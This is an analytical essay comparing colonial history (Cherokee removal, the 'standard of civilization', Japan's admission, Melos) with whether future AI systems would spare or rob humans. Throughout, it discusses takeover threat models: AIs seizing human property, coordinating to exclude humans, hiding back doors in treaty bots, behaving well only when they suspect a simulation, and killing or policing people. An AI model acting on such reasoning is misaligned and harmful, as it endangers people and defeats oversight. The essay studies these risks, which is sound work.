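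The settlers had ordinary reasons to want the Cherokees' land. Gold miners rushed in from 1829. Georgia extended its laws over the territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there, but Georgia ignored the ruling, Jackson did not enforce it, and the state gave the land to white Georgians by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees, some 16,000 people, to move to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died.

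White Georgians do not seem to have feared for their own farms, and tens of thousands of them entered the lottery for Cherokee land. Removal set a precedent for other Native peoples, who were on the same side of the racial line as the Cherokees and had much more to fear. The Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles also lost most of their south-eastern land in the 1830s.

The policy did harm the United States. The Seminoles fought removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost at least $30 million. Assadi argues that breaking its promises to the Cherokees also made peoples farther west less willing to negotiate, which worsened later wars. This is plausible but hard to measure, because the United States had broken treaties before Jackson. Western peoples also kept signing treaties, often because they had no better choice, until Congress ended the practice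 in 1871. Most of the harm to the United States fell on soldiers, taxpayers and later settlers, while the winners of the lottery kept the land.

An AI could gain by robbing humans even if the robbery left AIs as a group worse off. Suppose there are 100 AIs, and one gains 10 by robbing humans. If every AI, including the robber, loses 1 because it is less secure, the group ends up 90 worse off, but the robber is still 9 ahead. The lost security would not deter the robber, so the other AIs would have to punish it.

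Assadi argues that historical cases such as Tasmania differ because the two sides did not start out inside one legal system, whereas AIs would develop under human law. The Cherokees were only partly outside the American legal system. They were a separate nation that held its land in common, and most were not American citizens, but they had treaties with the United States and the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour. Their legal protection failed because the officials who had to enforce it did not want to. Anthony Johnson and Germany's Jews had belonged much more fully to the legal systems that later acted against them.

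The history of one group of Cherokees supports Assadi's view. Several hundred Cherokees in North Carolina lived outside the Cherokee nation's boundary and under state law. A white trader, William Holland Thomas, lobbied for them and bought land in his own name for their use. They escaped removal, and their descendants belong to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Being inside the legal system helped them, as did having a member of the stronger group who would hold property for them.

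Filan worried that one AI's seizure of human property could set off others, and imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. A seizure would make everyone's property less secure, so the other AIs would have less to protect by holding back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. Filan replied that Andrew Jackson would have been hard to police. AIs that cooperated well enough might be able to restrain even their most powerful member, but they would also find it easier to agree to rob only humans.

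## Whether humans could be parties to agreements among AI systems

The precedent argument assumes that each AI judges the others by what they have done. If an AI could examine a rival's mind and see that the rival would never rob another AI, it would have no reason for alarm when the rival robbed humans. Humans would then need more direct protection, such as being parties to the agreements AIs make with one another.

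An agreement can protect someone who is not a party to it. In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, which helped many whale populations recover. But the whales had promised nothing, and they could not object when Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. A *party to an agreement* is an agent whose promises the others can check and whose rights they undertake to respect. A party can complain about a breach, stop doing what it promised, and refuse new terms.

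### The standard of civilization

Nineteenth-century European governments decided which other states counted as full parties to international law by a test their lawyers called "civilization". A state that passed moved from the "civilizing" half of Keene's dual order to the tolerant half. Gerrit Gong reconstructed the test in a 1984 book, and Prott's (1987) review of it, *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, lists five requirements. A civilized state protected life, property and the freedom to trade, especially for foreigners. It had a working bureaucracy and some ability to defend itself. It obeyed international law, including the laws of war, and its courts and published laws gave justice to foreigners and natives alike. It kept permanent diplomatic links. Finally, it followed the customs of the states already inside, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and the burning of widows. Gong called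 the reasoning circular, because Europeans defined civilization by their own norms and then found that countries with other norms lacked it.

In countries that failed the test, Western residents answered to their own consuls' courts instead of local judges, an arrangement called *extraterritoriality*. Western governments got this privilege by treaty, often by threatening force. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 by threatening to bombard the city. That treaty and later ones kept Chinese import duties low and put British residents under British courts.

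Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, doubts that there was ever a definite standard of civilization. The English lawyer Thomas Lawrence wrote that no general rule could fix how much civilization a state needed, and left each case to the powers that had to deal with it. Lawyers did not even agree on how a new state was admitted. Thomas Walker required "regular recognition" without defining it, while William Hall thought a state hardly needed to declare its accession expressly. Lawyers found it easier to say who was excluded. In 1883 the Scottish lawyer James Lorimer divided humanity into three zones. He thought Europe and the Americas deserved full political recognition, and Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan partial recognition, while everyone else deserved recognition only as human beings.

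### Japan's admission

Japan accepted unequal treaties in the 1850s, after American warships arrived. In December 1871 it sent a mission to the United States and Europe to ask for better terms. The American secretary of state was sympathetic but did nothing, according to Lai. The European governments' treaties entitled them to any advantage Japan gave any other country, so they planned to claim whatever the Americans gained from a revision while keeping all their old privileges. In Berlin, Otto von Bismarck told the envoys that great powers followed the law of nations when it served them and otherwise relied on force.

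Japan reformed its laws and built up its military. In the 1880s and 1890s it adopted a constitution modelled on Prussia's, and foreign experts helped it draft new criminal, civil and procedural codes. On 16 July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan after five years, and other Western powers soon signed similar treaties. On 1 August Japan declared war on China. Legal advisers accompanied its forces and later published accounts in French, English and German of how faithfully Japan had obeyed the laws of war.

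Those accounts played down what happened at Port Arthur, a Chinese naval base that the Japanese army captured that November. The Oxford law professor Thomas Holland wrote that soldiers had gone on massacring non-combatants, including women and children, for four days. He still concluded that, apart from this outburst, Japan had behaved as well as the most civilized nations of Western Europe. Extraterritoriality in Japan ended in 1899. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, and after Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Western governments began upgrading their legations in Tokyo to embassies.

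People have disagreed ever since about whether Japan earned this admission through reform or military power. Okakura wrote bitterly in *The Book of Tea* that the average Westerner had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilized once it began "wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields". Kimura notes in a review of *British Extraterritoriality in Korea, 1884-1910* that Japanese high-school classes also credit the victories over China and Russia. But Britain agreed to give up its courts before Japan had beaten either country. Reform had made the concession easier by giving British residents local courts they could accept. Britain also had a strategic motive. Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, lists Britain's growing worry about Russian expansion in Asia among the usual explanations. Lai thinks the powers might have gone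 back on the new treaties if Japan had lost the war or fought it lawlessly.

Other countries' experiences help to separate the two causes, legal reform and military strength. Siam recovered authority over foreigners through treaties in the 1920s and 1930s, as it completed its own legal codes. It had not defeated a Western power, though it had sent troops to help the Allies in the First World War. The Ottoman Empire also reformed its laws, and a treaty formally admitted it to the European legal system in 1856. But the powers did not accept the end of their privileges there until 1923, after Turkey had won a war. China's fleet had about the same tonnage as Japan's when the two went to war in 1894, but China lost the war. Extraterritoriality lasted there until 1943, when Britain and the United States were China's allies against Japan. Reform seems to have made admission acceptable to the powers,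 while strength or usefulness gave them a reason to grant it.

Admission did not bring Japan equal treatment. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made Japan give back the Liaodong peninsula, which it had just won from China. Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911, and in 1919 the Paris Peace Conference did not adopt its proposal for a clause on racial equality. Miyazaki argues that obeying the rules earned a country only ordinary membership, and that Japan rose higher by learning to use the law in its own interest, including to explain away Port Arthur. The criteria for admission could also change. Göl (2026), in *Roundtable Review of Hendrik Spruyt, The World Imagined*, describes Europe's criteria as arbitrary and sees the same exclusion in Turkey's long wait to join the European Union, although disputes over Cyprus and human rights have also held Turkey back.

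Japan's admission also did not help the countries still outside. Suzuki's *Civilization and Empire* describes a "Janus-faced" international society that aimed at cooperation among "civilized" states and often coerced everyone else. Japan learned to do both. In 1876 it forced Korea to sign a treaty much like the ones it was trying to escape, and in 1910 it annexed the country.

### How AIs might come to trust one another

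AIs choosing partners might care more about whether they could rely on a promise than about customs. Assadi takes from bargaining theory two reasons why rivals can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. A party may be unable to prove its strength without revealing the secrets that make it strong, and it may be unable to bind its future self to keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describe several ways in which AIs might overcome such obstacles but humans could not.

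AIs might inspect each other's minds. One could study a copy of a rival and run it through invented situations to see how it behaves. Assadi, who is sceptical of much of this, told Filan that simulation would clearly be useful, since anyone going into business with someone would like to run that person through a thousand scenarios to check for fraud. Filan added that developers can keep a record of everything an AI learned from, which nobody has for a human.

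A thousand simulations would almost certainly expose a partner that cheated in one situation out of 100. If it cheated in one out of 10,000, the chance of catching it would be only about 10 per cent. The most dangerous partner would wait for a rare opportunity, such as a chance to take everything, and might behave well whenever it suspected a simulation. The inspector would therefore need to understand how the AI worked inside. Assadi objects that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and are more like brains than like software that engineers can formally verify. Assadi adds that people can scan human brains, but agrees with Filan that researchers understand AI systems better than they understand brains.

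AIs that could not read each other might redesign themselves to be readable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would be a lot of trouble, but think dependable trust would make enough new deals possible to justify it. Filan also thought designers could make AIs easier to examine, but admitted that progress so far had come mostly from making them bigger and more confusing. An AI would also have to convince its rivals that it had not hidden an unreadable copy of itself elsewhere.

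Two AIs could instead build a third one together to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls this a "treaty bot" and finds it the most intriguing of the proposals. Each side would have to trust only the new AI, which both had watched from the start, rather than the other side's mind. But Assadi warns that one builder could put a back door in it, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to design or inspect such a system.

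Merging would go further, because it would leave no separate parties to betray each other. The rivals would combine their minds or hand their power to a single successor that pursued a mixture of their goals. Assadi sees no point in merging. Developers do average two models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, to improve performance, although Assadi told Filan that nobody does this for any purpose. The models were usually trained from the same starting point, so this is weak evidence that AIs with different goals could merge.

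Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. As long as they still have to predict one another partly from past behaviour, an AI that robs humans could damage its reputation with other AIs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIs will act as one, but a weaker reply to the worry that humans will be left out of their agreements. AIs would not need perfect trust to agree on taking from humans, only enough for that one bargain.

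### What humans could check

Humans might not qualify as parties because AIs could not check their promises, though this may matter little, since a weak party does less harm by breaking a promise. The greater difficulty is that humans might be unable to check what AIs offered them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that some minds might be skilled enough to spot and refuse every swindle, but that humans are extremely unlikely to be among them.

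Suppose AIs offer people designs for a treaty bot, and half of the designs contain a hidden flaw. A sound design is worth 10 to people, and a flawed one costs them 100. Accepting designs blindly would cost people 45 on average. If they can catch a fraction d of the flawed designs without rejecting any sound ones, accepting the rest pays only if

0.5 × 10 > 0.5 × (1 − d) × 100

so they must catch more than 90 per cent of the flaws. If they can't, they should refuse every design, and even an honest AI would gain nothing by offering them a sound one. Dishonest AIs would also learn which flaws people tended to miss, so d would probably fall over time.

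People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves. For example, a fairly simple program can confirm a mathematical proof that no human could have found. An AI might similarly prove that a treaty bot would keep to the treaty's terms, and people could rely on the proof without understanding the bot. However, somebody would first have to define "does not cheat humans" precisely enough for a proof, and a proof based on the wrong definition would not protect anyone.

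### Ants and ice cream sellers

Assadi reports the AI researcher Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they cannot talk to them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if people could explain the job and agree on payment with them. AIs can talk to people, so this barrier would not prevent trade between them.

The argument counters the claim, drawn from the example of the ants, that a large gap in intelligence rules out trade. It does less to show that the stronger side would keep its word. Europeans talked through interpreters to the peoples they colonized, and signed many treaties that they later broke. Hume's powerless creatures could reason, and presumably talk, but he thought nobody would owe them justice.

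Filan suspected that AIs might find ways of coordinating that are as far beyond human language as language is beyond anything animals have. Filan argued that it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already found every major way of coordinating, but could not say what the next one would be, and said that people might be unable to understand it. Assadi replied that there might be no further leap of that kind. If there were, Assadi argued, some AIs would probably fail to make it too, and they would have their own reasons to resist a rule that protected only those that had made it.

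Rules keep Assadi's ice cream seller safe beside Amazon even though he is not a party to most of its contracts. His own deals are easy to check, because a customer either pays or does not. Humans could ask AIs for similarly simple terms, such as staying out of a certain territory or supplying a certain amount of electricity every day, and could see for themselves whether the AIs kept them.

Humans would find out that an AI had broken an agreement only after it had done so. An ice cream seller who is robbed loses a day's stock and can call the police, but humans might lose everything at once and have nobody to call. AIs that could read each other's minds would have a great advantage over humans, because they might detect a betrayal while the traitor was still planning it.

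### Upgraded humans and AI representatives

Japan took about forty years to go from signing its unequal treaties to ending extraterritoriality, and it did so largely by learning. Assadi suggests that humans could also improve themselves enough to keep up. One possibility is a *digital emulation*, a working copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer. AIs could copy and examine an emulation much as they examine each other. Filan expected AIs to remain easier to upgrade because designers can build them to be upgraded. Evolution did not build brains that way, and copying a brain does not change its design. Assadi answered that humans would have so much property at stake that even expensive upgrades could be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unrealistic to augment humans to compete with superintelligence. They think people could instead hold back AI development and work on augmentation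 first.

Japan's reformers could read European laws, hire European lawyers and expect the rules to stay much the same while they learned them. AIs might change their methods of checking one another faster than people could adopt them. Passing the test would make an agreement possible, but it wouldn't give AIs a reason to want one. Britain had wanted an ally in Asia, and upgraded humans would need something comparable to offer. A small group of upgraded humans might reach an agreement with AIs and then dominate everyone else, as Japan dominated Korea.

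People could instead appoint an AI they trusted to inspect designs and negotiate for them. Japan used foreign experts similarly, but its officials learned enough law to judge the experts' work. People could not judge the work of a superhuman AI, so they would need to know in advance that it was loyal. They might start with an AI weak enough to test thoroughly, have it check a stronger one, and repeat the process with increasingly strong AIs. If each check independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance of ten checks all being right would be about 60 per cent.

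Even a loyal representative can fail. William Holland Thomas, a trader, held land in his own name for Cherokees in North Carolina. When he fell deep into debt, his creditors tried to take the land, and the Cherokees had to go to court in the 1870s to secure it.

Developers who could build a dependably loyal representative would have solved much of the alignment problem. Assadi hoped that AIs with property rights would willingly pay their wages to their makers. Filan similarly argued that developers who could make AIs do that could probably make them do whatever the developers wanted. Representatives would therefore matter most if some developers had built loyal AIs and others had not. The loyal AIs could refuse to deal with any AI that did not leave humans alone. This would protect humans, but the AIs would be the parties to the agreement, and humans would have to rely on them to report whether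 everyone was keeping it.

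## Treating the weak well as insurance against the strong

An AI that had promised humans nothing might still spare them because it could one day be the weaker party. People or other AIs might build something stronger, or older and stronger systems might already exist elsewhere in the universe. If such an agent would treat the AI as the AI had treated humans, sparing humans would be insurance, since the AI would give up a little to reduce its risk of losing everything.

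Treating the weak well could protect an AI from stronger agents in several ways. A stronger agent might examine the AI's record. Or it might reason as the AI does, which would make the AI's choice evidence of what the stronger agent will choose. The AI might also be in a simulation whose makers are watching how it behaves.

### A stronger agent that examines the record

Imagine a long line of civilizations, each of which meets a weaker one and may later meet a stronger one. If the stronger side spares the weaker, each gets a payoff of 2. If it robs the weaker, it gets 3 and the weaker gets nothing. A civilization in the middle of the line therefore gets 4 in total if everyone spares, but only 3 if everyone robs, because it gets nothing from its meeting with the stronger side.

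Civilizations could keep sparing each other by following a rule of sparing anyone weaker, except those who robbed somebody they should have spared. Let p be the chance of later meeting a stronger civilization that follows this rule. Sparing brings 2 + 2p on average and robbing brings 3, so sparing is better if p is more than one half. But if nobody follows the rule, p is zero and everybody does best by robbing. The rule could therefore sustain itself once it was common, but universal robbing would be just as stable.

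If humans owned little, a much smaller p would be enough to protect them, because an AI would be risking everything for a small gain, as with the fear of being next. Impatience would raise the p required. If an AI valued each year 1 per cent less than the one before, a loss a thousand years away would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same loss today.

The stronger agent would also need to find out how the AI had treated humans. Living humans would be good evidence of restraint, but an AI could produce that evidence by keeping a few thousand people in comfort and taking everything else. It would give up much less that way than by restraining itself, and a visitor who had never seen Earth might not notice the difference.

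### Similar reasoners making the same choice

*Superrationality* means choosing as if similar reasoners will make the same choice, so that one's own choice is evidence about theirs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983. In one version of his example, each of 20 people can either give $2 to every other player or keep $5. Each does better by keeping the $5, whatever the others do, but if all give, each receives $38. Players who know they think alike have reason to give, because each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion.

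The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends the idea to agents who can never repay one another. In his "donation ladder", each player can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player down, and nobody knows their own position. If each player has an 80 per cent chance of making the same choice as the player above, giving brings $4 on average and keeping $3. At 65 per cent, giving brings $3.25 and keeping $3.75. The argument therefore works only if the agents reason fairly similarly.

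Oesterheld applies the ladder to a civilization whose leader discovers a primitive neighbour and is advised to destroy it and take its resources. Since civilizations hide their strength, she does not know whether a stronger one will someday face the same choice about hers. If she thinks other leaders reason much as she does, she has grounds to reject the advice, even though the neighbour can do nothing for her.

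This reasoning can fail when players learn their positions. The top player has nobody above to receive money from, so keeps it. The second player foresees this and keeps the money too, and each player below does the same. Players can avoid this outcome by following the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions. An AI built to reason this way might spare humans even if it knew that nothing stronger existed, but one built differently would gain nothing by starting to reason this way once it knew it was at the top.

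Humans would also have to count as players. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who does not reason superrationally, since the exclusion will never apply to them. Excluding anyone else is risky. An AI that protected only agents above human level would have reason to expect stronger agents to set their own threshold just above its level. But it is doubtful how many humans reason superrationally. When Hofstadter put a similar game to 20 friends and colleagues, 14 chose to keep the money.

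Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between agents on Earth, who have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. AIs that can study a rival's behaviour or inspect its mind would have little need to use their own decisions to guess what it will do. The argument from superrationality mainly concerns strangers an AI knows almost nothing about.

### Simulators and other civilizations

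In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole. They might be distant civilizations, gods, or the makers of a simulation in which we live. If advanced civilizations run vast numbers of simulated histories, most minds that seem to be living through a history like ours are simulated. An AI about to take over the Earth would have to consider that somebody might have staged the situation to see what it would do.

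Bostrom argues that we have prudential and moral reasons to follow any norms the host has, and to build AI that becomes a "good cosmic citizen". Members of the host might care about places they cannot reach. They could influence an AI there by predicting how it will behave and basing their own actions on that prediction in places the AI cares about. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), he recommends saving a bumblebee that strays into the house as a way to "play C with the great unknown", C meaning "cooperate".

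For this to protect humans, the host must exist, be able to affect what the AI wants, and favour mercy to the weak. The AI must also be able to work this out. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) points out that Bostrom assumes, among other things, that the host's members are rational, can coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Advanced civilizations might instead be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, or hide from one another for fear of attack.

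Even if there are cosmic norms, they might not favour humans. Bostrom allows that the norms could reflect the preferences of the host's members in proportion to their power. An AI might then be a good citizen by respecting other superintelligences and doing as it liked with everyone else, as in Keene's dual order.

*A Neglected Alignment Strategy* applies the simulation argument to several AIs at once. Each AI would have to worry that a rival proposing that they rob humans together was a test, and having more rivals would make it more likely that at least one was. If each of 50 rivals independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a test, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was. But the chances would not be independent, because either all the AIs are in a simulation or none are. AIs that could inspect each other's minds could also rule out many of the simpler tests.

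### Chu's simulation

Joseph Chu wrote a computer simulation to test whether agents benefit from cooperating with weaker ones. It is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's points are also its power. The payoffs depend on the difference in power between the two players, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. A player that cheats first against an opponent with a clean record gets a lasting "aggressor" label.

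A strategy called Avenger cooperates until another player cheats it, then never cooperates with that player again. It also punishes aggression against other players. Another strategy, Opportunist, cheats anyone weaker than itself and plays tit-for-tat with everyone else, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

By default, there are 150 players, 60 of whom never cheat first except against aggressors. About 25 per cent of these 60 are still alive at round 200, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others. When Chu started with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survived on average and no Opportunists did. Without any Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else. A milder strategy, which opened by cheating known aggressors but otherwise played tit-for-tat, did not prevent this.

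Chu then replaced the universal label with alliances, so that attacking one player made enemies of all its allies. In another test, half of all unprovoked attacks led the others to blame the victim. The cooperative players still usually won, though false blame left slightly fewer of them alive and helped the Opportunists a little. Chu guessed that aggressive players eventually attack a member of their own alliance, fail to shift the blame, and have no allies from then on.

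Opportunist resembles the dual order in that it deals fairly with the strong and preys on the weak. But it attacks anyone weaker, including its own allies, whereas European states often tolerated weak neighbours such as Denmark while conquering strong kingdoms in Africa. A player that always robbed outsiders but never attacked its allies would avoid the mistake that Chu thinks ruins the aggressive players. Its allies would have no reason to expel it unless they cared about the outsiders.

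Chu programmed the Avengers in the simulation to treat an attack on any player with a clean record as a crime, so they respond to attacks on outsiders too. If they avenged only attacks on members of their own group, players could rob outsiders without being punished. European governments similarly thought an attack on a European state called for a response, but they seldom thought so when one of them attacked an African kingdom.

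Chu's toy simulation shows that cooperative players can survive large differences in power if enough of them punish attacks on third parties. It can't show how many AIs would punish such attacks, because Chu chose the strategies and how many players used each. Other models are less encouraging. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* reports that unequal power reduced cooperation in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which two stranded drivers each want the other to clear the road but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Strategies that took account of relative power, as Opportunist does, had an advantage in the snowdrift game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

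### An AI that knows its rank, or fears the wrong judge

An AI doesn't need insurance if it is confident that it will never meet anything stronger. Being the strongest system on Earth would not justify that confidence, since the universe is nearly 14 billion years old and others may have had a long head start. But a superhuman AI could search the sky and better estimate whether anything stronger exists. Bostrom accepts that some prudential reasons for obeying cosmic norms depend on kinds of uncertainty that may not last. Humans would be safest while the AI was still unsure, and might lose their protection as it learned more.

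Fear of a stronger agent can also give an AI a reason to rob humans. An AI that expected to be attacked no matter how it had treated weaker agents might want every available resource for its defence. European powers often seized territory because they feared what a rival would do with it.

The AI would also have to guess what the stronger agent wanted. Assadi told Filan that trading with beings one knows nothing about makes no sense, because one can invent a being with any preferences. Assadi's example was Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that tortures people who did not help to create it. Someone who obeys one imaginary being has no good reason to ignore another that gives the opposite orders.

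Filan replied that some beings are more likely than others. Civilizations that evolved roughly as ours did might well value cooperation, and it is harder to see why many would evolve a wish to punish it. Assadi answered that beings could have reason to punish cooperation if they wanted something incompatible with it, even if they had no objection to cooperation itself. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value by sparing humans, and a judge could add or take away 100. Sparing them is worthwhile only if the chance of a judge who rewards mercy exceeds the chance of one who punishes it by more than one percentage point. Filan's point makes such a difference plausible, but nobody knows how large it is.

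In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who all try to give the same answer to a moral question, knowing only what helps civilizations survive and grow. Critch thinks they would agree that stealing is bad. A reader objected that a civilization that robs outsiders would split the question, and answer that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from others is good.

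Critch replied that stealing between groups is just stealing on a larger scale, because the groups belong to a bigger system that can prosper through trade or destroy itself through conflict. That is a good reason for groups of similar strength to leave each other alone, but a weaker reason to spare a group that can neither trade nor fight. Critch also conceded that if people were asked whether it is *better* to rob their own group or outsiders, the common answer might be outsiders.

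### Farm animals

People who expect to be weaker than AI could take out the same insurance by treating animals well, but Filan pointed out that they mostly don't. His impression was that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them still aren't.

Assadi replied that animals do not reciprocate. Pigs and cattle sometimes kill people, and chickens refrain only because they are too weak, so there is no general rule against killing that humans would be breaking. Filan objected that this was the wrong kind of reciprocity. Under the insurance argument, humans should spare pigs because they want AIs to spare humans, regardless of how pigs behave. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that later AIs are coming. Assadi also wondered whether the argument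 was a reason to become vegetarian again.

AIs may well think further ahead than most people do. But people who work on AI risk have already thought about how a more powerful agent might treat them, and most of them still eat meat. Perhaps they doubt that a future AI would care about their diet. An AI might likewise doubt that a stronger agent would care how it had treated humans.

Reciprocity could count against humans. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. A rule that protects only those who spared the weak would therefore exclude humans, and a stronger agent might not blame an AI for robbing them. In Chu's simulation, humans would carry the aggressor label. A rule that required mercy to everyone, whatever their record, would protect humans better, but it would give nobody a reason to build a good record.

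### Whether empires reasoned this way

People have made this argument to conquerors since antiquity. In 416 BC Athens demanded the surrender of Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. In Thucydides' account, the Athenians told the Melians that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. The Melians answered that fair treatment was in Athens' interest too, because if Athens ever fell, others would take terrible revenge. The Athenians said they would take that risk, and they killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

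Twelve years later Sparta defeated Athens, and according to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, citing the great service Athens had done Greece during the Persian invasions. Athens survived because of how it had once treated its peers, despite how it had treated the weak.

European governments limited their violence mostly toward each other, in case they were the victims next time. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned bullets that expand in the body, but only in wars between states that accepted the ban. A British delegate had argued that soldiers needed such bullets to stop "savages".

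People in the Spanish empire commonly feared judgment by God, whom no army could defeat. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas warned that God would punish Spain for destroying the peoples of the Americas, and told priests to refuse absolution to conquistadors who did not give back what they had taken. Some conquistadors left money to Indigenous communities in their wills. But Las Casas's opponent Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda maintained that God approved of the conquest, so Spaniards who feared the same God could disagree about what he wanted. When Charles V restricted settlers' rights over Indigenous labour in 1542, settlers in Peru rebelled, and he withdrew part of the law three years later.

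Thomas Jefferson came closest to stating the insurance argument from the stronger side. Writing about American slavery in the 1780s, he said he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just, and he considered "an exchange of situation" between masters and slaves possible. Yet he enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed fewer than a dozen.

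## Whether AI values would differ from imperial interests

Jefferson thought slavery was wrong but kept profiting from it. In the condition for restraint, his v was above zero but too small to outweigh what he gained. An AI could differ from slaveholders and empire-builders by having less to gain from mistreating people or by caring more about not mistreating them.

### What empires wanted

Historians have long argued over why Europeans built empires. In *Imperialism* (1902), the English writer J. A. Hobson blamed investors looking for profits abroad. In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that British ministers took much of East Africa mainly to guard the route to India. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that warrior classes kept conquering out of habit long after conquest had stopped serving any purpose. Most conquests had several motives,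 and an AI could share some of them more easily than others.

| Motive | Example | Could an AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | The East India Company's taxation of Bengal from 1765 | Yes, as a need for energy, materials and chips |
| Land for settlers | Sheep pasture in Tasmania | Yes, as a need for space and sunlight |
| Rivalry | Britain's settlement of Tasmania in 1803, partly to keep France out | Yes, if it has rivals or expects them |
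| Prestige | Germany's African colonies | Only if it learned to value status |
| Racial or religious doctrine | Spain's claim that the pope had given it the Americas | Only if it learned such a doctrine |

Resources and security are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would get further with more energy and chips, and so would one that wanted to cure diseases. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) applies this to an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. There is far more energy elsewhere in space than on Earth, but Soares argued that this wouldn't protect people, because the AI could use both. Britain similarly took Tasmania even though it had plenty of other land.

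Soares also described a strategic motive for killing humans. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and Soares thought killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough. A reader replied that even several AI guards for every human would take a negligible share of such an AI's resources. If the reader is right, this motive gives the AI a reason to police people but not to kill them.

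An arbitrary goal is less likely to lead an AI to seek prestige or spread a doctrine. Germany's colonies accounted for well under 1 per cent of its foreign trade by 1913 and attracted few settlers, but many Germans thought a great power should have them. From 1513, Spanish conquistadors had to read out the *Requerimiento* before attacking. It told people to submit to the Church and the Spanish crown or face war and enslavement, for which they themselves would be to blame. The conquistadors often read it in Spanish, which their listeners didn't understand.

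An AI could still pick up such ideas from people. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, saying that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this stage. The writing they learn from includes Sepúlveda's defence of conquest as well as Las Casas's attacks on it.

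Racial doctrine often gave conquerors an excuse for what they already wanted to do, as in Wolfe's comparison of Black and Native Americans. An AI without such ideas could still have the same motive. Doctrine itself did more harm when it led conquerors to act against their own interests. Trotha called his campaign in South West Africa a race war, and he destroyed people whom the colony needed. An AI free of racial hatred would probably not destroy people it needed, but they would have this protection only while the need lasted.

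An AI without contempt for people might also lack sympathy for them. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion for British abolitionists showing a kneeling African in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The appeal works on people who already think they owe something to a brother. Hume's "gentle usage" of powerless creatures also relied on human feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, call people's wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive" and expect AIs to end up with strange desires of their own. Amodei's point about pretraining is a reason to doubt that AIs will be so alien, although the human motives they inherit may not be the kind ones.

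### Whether scruples ever restrained an empire

Las Casas threatened Spaniards with God's judgment, but he also lobbied the Spanish court for half a century. His reports of settlers' cruelty helped persuade Charles V to issue the laws of 1542, which limited the settlers' power over Indigenous workers. But Charles also had a selfish reason to issue them, because he feared that the settlers would become a hereditary nobility he couldn't control from across the Atlantic. In 1550 he halted new conquests while Las Casas and Sepúlveda debated whether they were just. The judges never announced a clear verdict, and the conquests resumed. Las Casas's sympathy also had gaps. Early in his career he proposed bringing enslaved Africans to replace Indigenous labourers, which he later bitterly regretted.

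The politician Edmund Burke led the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for extorting money from Indian rulers and other abuses. Hastings's defence relied partly on the customs of Indian government. Burke called this "geographical morality", the idea that an Englishman's duties depended on where he was. The House of Lords tried Hastings from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him. Meanwhile, Parliament had put the East India Company under closer government control, and a new governor-general had raised officials' salaries and banned them from private trade. These reforms reduced plunder by individuals, but British conquest in India sped up soon afterwards. Burke wanted Britain to rule India justly rather than leave it.

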